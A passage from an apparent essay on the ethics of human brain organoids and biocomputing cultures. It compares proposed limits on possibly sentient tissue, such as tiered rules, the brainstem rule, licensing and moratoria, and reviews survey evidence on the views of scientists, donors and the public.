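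Under Koplin and Savulescu's proposal, from 20 weeks on, researchers would have to show that the expected benefits justify the possible harm and that non-sentient material wouldn't work instead. They would also have to use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity for suffering than the experiment needs. Severe, lasting suffering would be acceptable only for a critically important purpose. Koplin and Savulescu also suggest editing an organoid's genes so that it can't feel pain.

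The third tier is for mature organoids that interact with their surroundings and might develop advanced mental abilities. Researchers would have to screen them for such abilities and meet any resulting needs, possibly including company.

This is stricter than current practice, but it still allows experiments on conscious organoids. Koplin and Savulescu reserve absolute protection for persons and point out that most societies already allow harmful research on mice, which are conscious.

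The 20-week threshold is hard to apply because it could refer to either cell maturity or brain anatomy. *Playing Brains* reports that after two and a half months in culture, cortical neurons resemble those of a fetus 19 to 24 weeks after conception. If the threshold refers to cell maturity, the restrictions would cover most organoids older than about three months, and perhaps the neurons in a CL1. Koplin and Savulescu seem to mean anatomy, in which case the restrictions could cover almost none of the field, because no organoid yet has the overall structure of a 20-week fetal brain.

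Birch proposes a different threshold, the "brainstem rule". An organoid of any size becomes a sentience candidate if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count. The rule extends Birch's comparison with brain death and allows for theories such as Merker's, in which the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, has the central role. Birch hopes that researchers with very different theories can support it. Meeting the rule wouldn't prove that an organoid is sentient, and an organoid might become a candidate in some other way.

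If a type of organoid is a sentience candidate, Birch offers two responses. One is a ban on creating that type, either for a fixed time or indefinitely. The other is a licence like the one British scientists need for animal experiments, with a review of harms and benefits and a requirement to explain why a simpler organoid would not do.

Licensing, unlike a ban, requires a committee to judge whether an experiment minimizes harm, which it can't do without knowing what is good or bad for the tissue. Browning and Veit (2023), in *The welfare of brain organoids*, note that there is very little guidance on what protecting an organoid's welfare would mean. Worse, such tissue might fail the second half of Birch's definition, and our ignorance would then leave it unprotected. Birch could reply that refusing to create the tissue is a precaution that requires no knowledge of its needs. That argument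 favours banning the first systems of this kind and introducing licences later if researchers learn more.

A third approach is to set triggers for extra review. Size is the simplest trigger but a poor guide to sentience. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics prefers triggers based on the tissue's biological complexity, its setting (such as a closed loop) and the aims of the research, such as reproducing responses to pain. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research*, a review of 86 articles, want committees to require a monitoring plan and criteria for ending the experiment, both set in advance. For example, a team might agree to stop if sleep-wake cycles appear. Guo and Zhang also propose banning neural organoids with "human-like sentience". The ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, since they list detecting sentience as an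 unsolved problem, and it would seem to permit an organoid that suffers like a mouse.

The most drastic option is a general moratorium like the one the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for in 2021, which would last until 2050 and cover research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Metzinger was mainly concerned with machines, but *Playing Brains* applies his argument about artificial suffering to successors of DishBrain and concludes that their developers should proceed cautiously. Neither Birch nor Koplin and Savulescu would stop all organoid research. Koplin and Savulescu call the prospect of stopping it "no less alarming" than the possibility of conscious organoids.

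### Two test cases

A present-day CL1 has about 200,000 neurons in a flat layer and a closed loop. A hypothetical assembloid would join cortex, thalamus, retina and a working brainstem, have its own blood vessels, sleep and wake, and control a simulated body. Simpler versions of some of these parts already exist. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites a 2025 paper on organoids that combine tissue from the cerebrum, the midbrain and hindbrain, and blood vessels, though they still lack long-range connections and a complete vascular network.

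| Limit | CL1-type culture | Future assembloid |
|---|---|---|
| Koplin and Savulescu | Any use, under ordinary tissue rules | Only important research that needs it, with screening and care for its welfare |
| Birch | Any use; not a candidate under the brainstem rule | None under a ban; under a licence, work whose benefits justify the risk |
| Review above one million neurons | Any use, without extra review | Whatever the reviewers approve, if it is large enough |
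| Review based on features, setting and aims | Whatever the reviewers approve, because of the closed loop | Whatever the reviewers approve |
| Moratorium on sentience candidates | Any use | None |
| Moratorium on all closed-loop neural tissue | None | None |

Koplin and Savulescu's third tier is for mature organoids that might develop advanced abilities. It mentions interaction with the environment, which a CL1 culture has in a crude form, but the culture stays in the first tier unless the tiers depend on the age of its cells. The rest periods that the Dresden team gave its culture don't matter under the brainstem rule, because a timetable is not a system that regulates arousal. Software that switched a culture between sleep-like and waking states would come closer to the artificial brainstem that Birch warns about.

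Most of the proposals would therefore let a customer train a CL1 to trade shares. Only the trigger based on setting would require a review first, which seems about right for a product whose makers are adding structure and connections. The review need not cover every customer, since the cultures are so similar. A company could submit each design once, and again before linking units together or making the supply of nutrients depend on performance.

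Koplin and Savulescu's conditions might allow the assembloid to be used to study severe epilepsy if no simpler tissue would do, but would not allow it to be used for share trading, because an ordinary computer can do that.

### What limits would cost

Researchers have used organoids to study how the Zika virus damages the developing brain, and to look for early changes in autism and schizophrenia. They could do much of this work on tissue that nobody considers a candidate for sentience. But even a targeted limit would hinder some useful research. Conditions such as depression probably involve many brain regions at once, so the most helpful models may be the first to exceed the limit.

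Limits could also hurt animals. If a committee blocks an experiment on an organoid that might be sentient, the researchers may do it on mice, which certainly are. Birch insists on consistency between the two cases. Suppose ten organoids could replace one mouse, and each would suffer as much as the mouse if it could suffer at all. Using the organoids would then reduce expected suffering as long as the chance that they are sentient is below one in ten. There is no agreed estimate of that chance, but a committee can at least consider whether it is probably above or below one in ten.

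Organoid research doesn't always avoid using animals, however. Many organoids grow in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, one mouse yields enough for 64 to 192 organoids, so a thousand organoids require between 5 and 16 mice. The Council also reports concerns that interest in transplanting organoids into animals could increase demand for laboratory animals.

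Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues suggest using neural tissue from human embryos as another substitute, and studying it before consciousness could plausibly begin. This tissue has a more natural structure than an organoid. The proposal is acceptable only to people who accept embryo research, and it faces technical obstacles. Many countries also prohibit keeping embryos in culture beyond 14 days.

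Having no limits is also risky. In Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, Emily Jackson warns that fast-moving science can provoke sudden, disproportionate rules that stop research altogether. Setting modest limits early might prevent such a reaction to a later scandal.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a limit that applies only to tissue with a working brainstem, since that would affect few laboratories today, but it is false for a limit that covers every organoid older than three months.

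### Medicine and computing

The threshold for concern should be the same whether a culture is used in a drug trial or a trading program. If random pulses hurt the culture, they hurt it equally in both, and if it feels nothing, neither use can harm it.

Above the threshold, purpose matters a great deal, because the benefits have to justify the risk. Medical researchers can often say they need human neurons because those are what they are studying. A computing company has the harder task of explaining why it shouldn't use silicon instead. The savings in energy and data that companies promise would be a good reason, but the companies would have to demonstrate them first. The European Union similarly bans animal tests for cosmetics but permits them for medicines.

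A reviewer could ask whether a non-living system could do each task. Sorting projects by customer instead would be a mistake, because drug companies and programmers can rent the same machine, and research on how cultures learn may help neurologists.

Computing also raises a concern about where the field is heading. Some scientists interviewed by Lavazza and Chinaia stressed that current research doesn't aim to create consciousness. Biocomputing companies don't aim to create it either, but they do aim for learning and interaction, and sentience might be a foreseeable side effect. Gaillard and colleagues think the prospect of deliberately building computers from organoids strengthens the concern about moral status.

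### What scientists, donors and the public think

Lavazza and Chinaia's study is often the source for claims about what organoid scientists believe. The two researchers held 21 interviews over Zoom between December 2020 and February 2022, averaging 33 minutes each. They worked from a list of questions but varied the order and number as each conversation developed, so the participants did not all answer the same questions. The study reports its results as ranges.

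| View | Scientists who expressed it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Doubt that today's organoids are becoming conscious | 17–21 |
| Doubt that future organoids will | 4–9 |
| Detecting consciousness should change how researchers use organoids | 10–16 |
| No ethically relevant difference from other tissue | 10–16 |
| Current guidelines are sufficient | 10–16 |
| Donors should give specific consent for organoids | 10–16 |

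Lavazza and Chinaia conclude that the scientific community does not yet consider consciousness a pertinent concern. The interviews support this for present organoids but much less for future ones, since fewer than half of the participants expressed doubt that future organoids could be conscious. A later paper on the interviews, *Human brain organoids and their ethical issues*, goes further and reports general agreement that even rudimentary sentience won't appear soon, "nor potentially in a distant future".

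The sample is also a weak basis for claims about the whole field. More than three-quarters of the laboratory heads the researchers contacted did not agree to take part, and all the participants had a Western background. Those who declined may have been even less worried, as Lavazza and Chinaia suggest, or they may have preferred not to discuss a sensitive subject. All the interviews took place before the DishBrain paper was published in a journal.

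There is even less evidence about donors. Lavazza and Chinaia cite three interview-based studies of patients, two Dutch and one American. Patients and laypeople strongly favoured detailed consent, and some wanted full authority over the kind of research done with their cells. Such studies can show what some donors care about, but not how many donors share those concerns.

Lius's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* describes the largest survey, in which John Evans of the University of California, San Diego, questioned nearly 5,000 Americans in 2021. Of these, 38 percent believed that an organoid could share the thoughts of the person who donated the cells. Hank Greely, who has worked with Evans on the ethics of organoids, considers this scientifically implausible, but thinks scientists should listen to such worries as well as explain the science better.

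The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that Evans's participants were less willing to support transplants of organoids into animals when the description called the animals "humanised". Public engagement elsewhere suggests that people like organoid research more if it could replace animal experiments. Nobody had studied public views of neural organoids in Britain when the Council published its report.

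None of these opinions is evidence of whether an organoid feels anything. The 38 percent had not detected thoughts in organoids, and the scientist who told Lavazza and Chinaia that organoids look like "something you take out of your nose" was describing their appearance. Experts know what the tissue contains, so their doubts about present organoids deserve weight, but confident experts have been wrong about feeling before. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recall that doctors once believed newborn babies felt no pain.

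Opinion matters more in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on values. Organoid scientists have no special authority on whether a better drug justifies a small chance of creating something that suffers, and they have a professional interest in the answer. Donors' objections count even if the donors are wrong about the biology, because the cells came from their bodies.

Many of the scientists told Lavazza and Chinaia that they would change their practice if someone detected consciousness in an organoid. No test can do that yet, so this promise doesn't currently commit them to anything. It would be more useful to know what risk they, the donors and the public would accept until there is a test, and whether they would accept the same risk for a cheaper computer as for a treatment.
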